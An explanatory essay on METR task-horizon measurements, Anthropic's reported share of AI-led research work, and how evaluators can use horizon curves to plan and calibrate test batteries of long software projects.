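If Anthropic's models were much better at real work, data from OpenAI and Google would be weak evidence of what the best available AI can do. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. But "leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision, so the figure isn't a success rate. It also relies partly on ratings that Claude generated.

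In its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, METR found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. This is evidence of fast progress on the kind of task that horizons already cover, but it doesn't show how often Claude finishes a messy eight-hour job. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam has asked Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

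The replies weaken Naam's largest ratios and his account of the trend, but a gap of roughly ten to thirty times remains if people read METR's hours as an employee's hours. Naam is right that this reading is badly wrong. The gap is much weaker evidence that METR mismeasured its own tasks, because differences in whose hours are counted could explain much of it.

### How to use task horizon in a battery

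Task horizons are safest to use for comparing models, because errors in the human times affect all the models in similar ways as long as the tasks stay the same. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on the software tasks without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996). *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, found that two different curves ranked the models in much the same order. It recommends reading horizons as summaries of one benchmark rather than as fixed properties of a model.

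Task horizon can also help designers decide which projects are worth paying for. If a model has a 40-hour horizon and the usual slope, its success rate should fall from 80% on tasks of about 8 hours to 20% on tasks of about 200 hours. Projects in that range are the most likely to reveal differences between models, so a tester with money for only 20 new projects should build most of them in that range. If the prediction is wrong, the tester loses some efficiency but still has real results.

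A designer can use the curve to fill gaps within the range of task lengths already tested. A battery with plenty of 5-hour and 20-hour software tasks doesn't need many 10-hour ones, provided they are the same kind of work. The curve can't replace the longest band of tasks, because there are no results from even longer tasks to constrain the estimate.

A short task horizon can be evidence against a claim of generality. If a model has a two-hour horizon on tidy software tasks, the curve predicts about 2% success on month-long ones, and messier requirements would probably lower that further. A tester could then reasonably decline to pay for many full runs. This reasoning applies to software projects and shouldn't be extended to fields where success doesn't fall with project length.

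A long task horizon can't establish that a system can complete long projects. Suppose a battery requires at least 50% success on week-long projects before a system counts as general. A model with a reported 40-hour horizon would seem to just meet that requirement, but OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour jobs its researchers gave them. Designers therefore have to use completed projects to test whether a system meets such a requirement.

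Those projects can also make the horizon more useful. A company could give an agent 40 jobs its staff have already finished, record how long each took them, and compare the agent's success rate with the curve's prediction. If the curve predicts 80% and the agent achieves 45%, the company can use the gap to correct predictions for similar jobs, but should measure it again with each new model. A report should give the kind of work, whose hours it counts, the longest task that a person actually completed, and Nguyen and Fithian's plot of difficulty against human time, so that others can judge whether the correction might apply to them.
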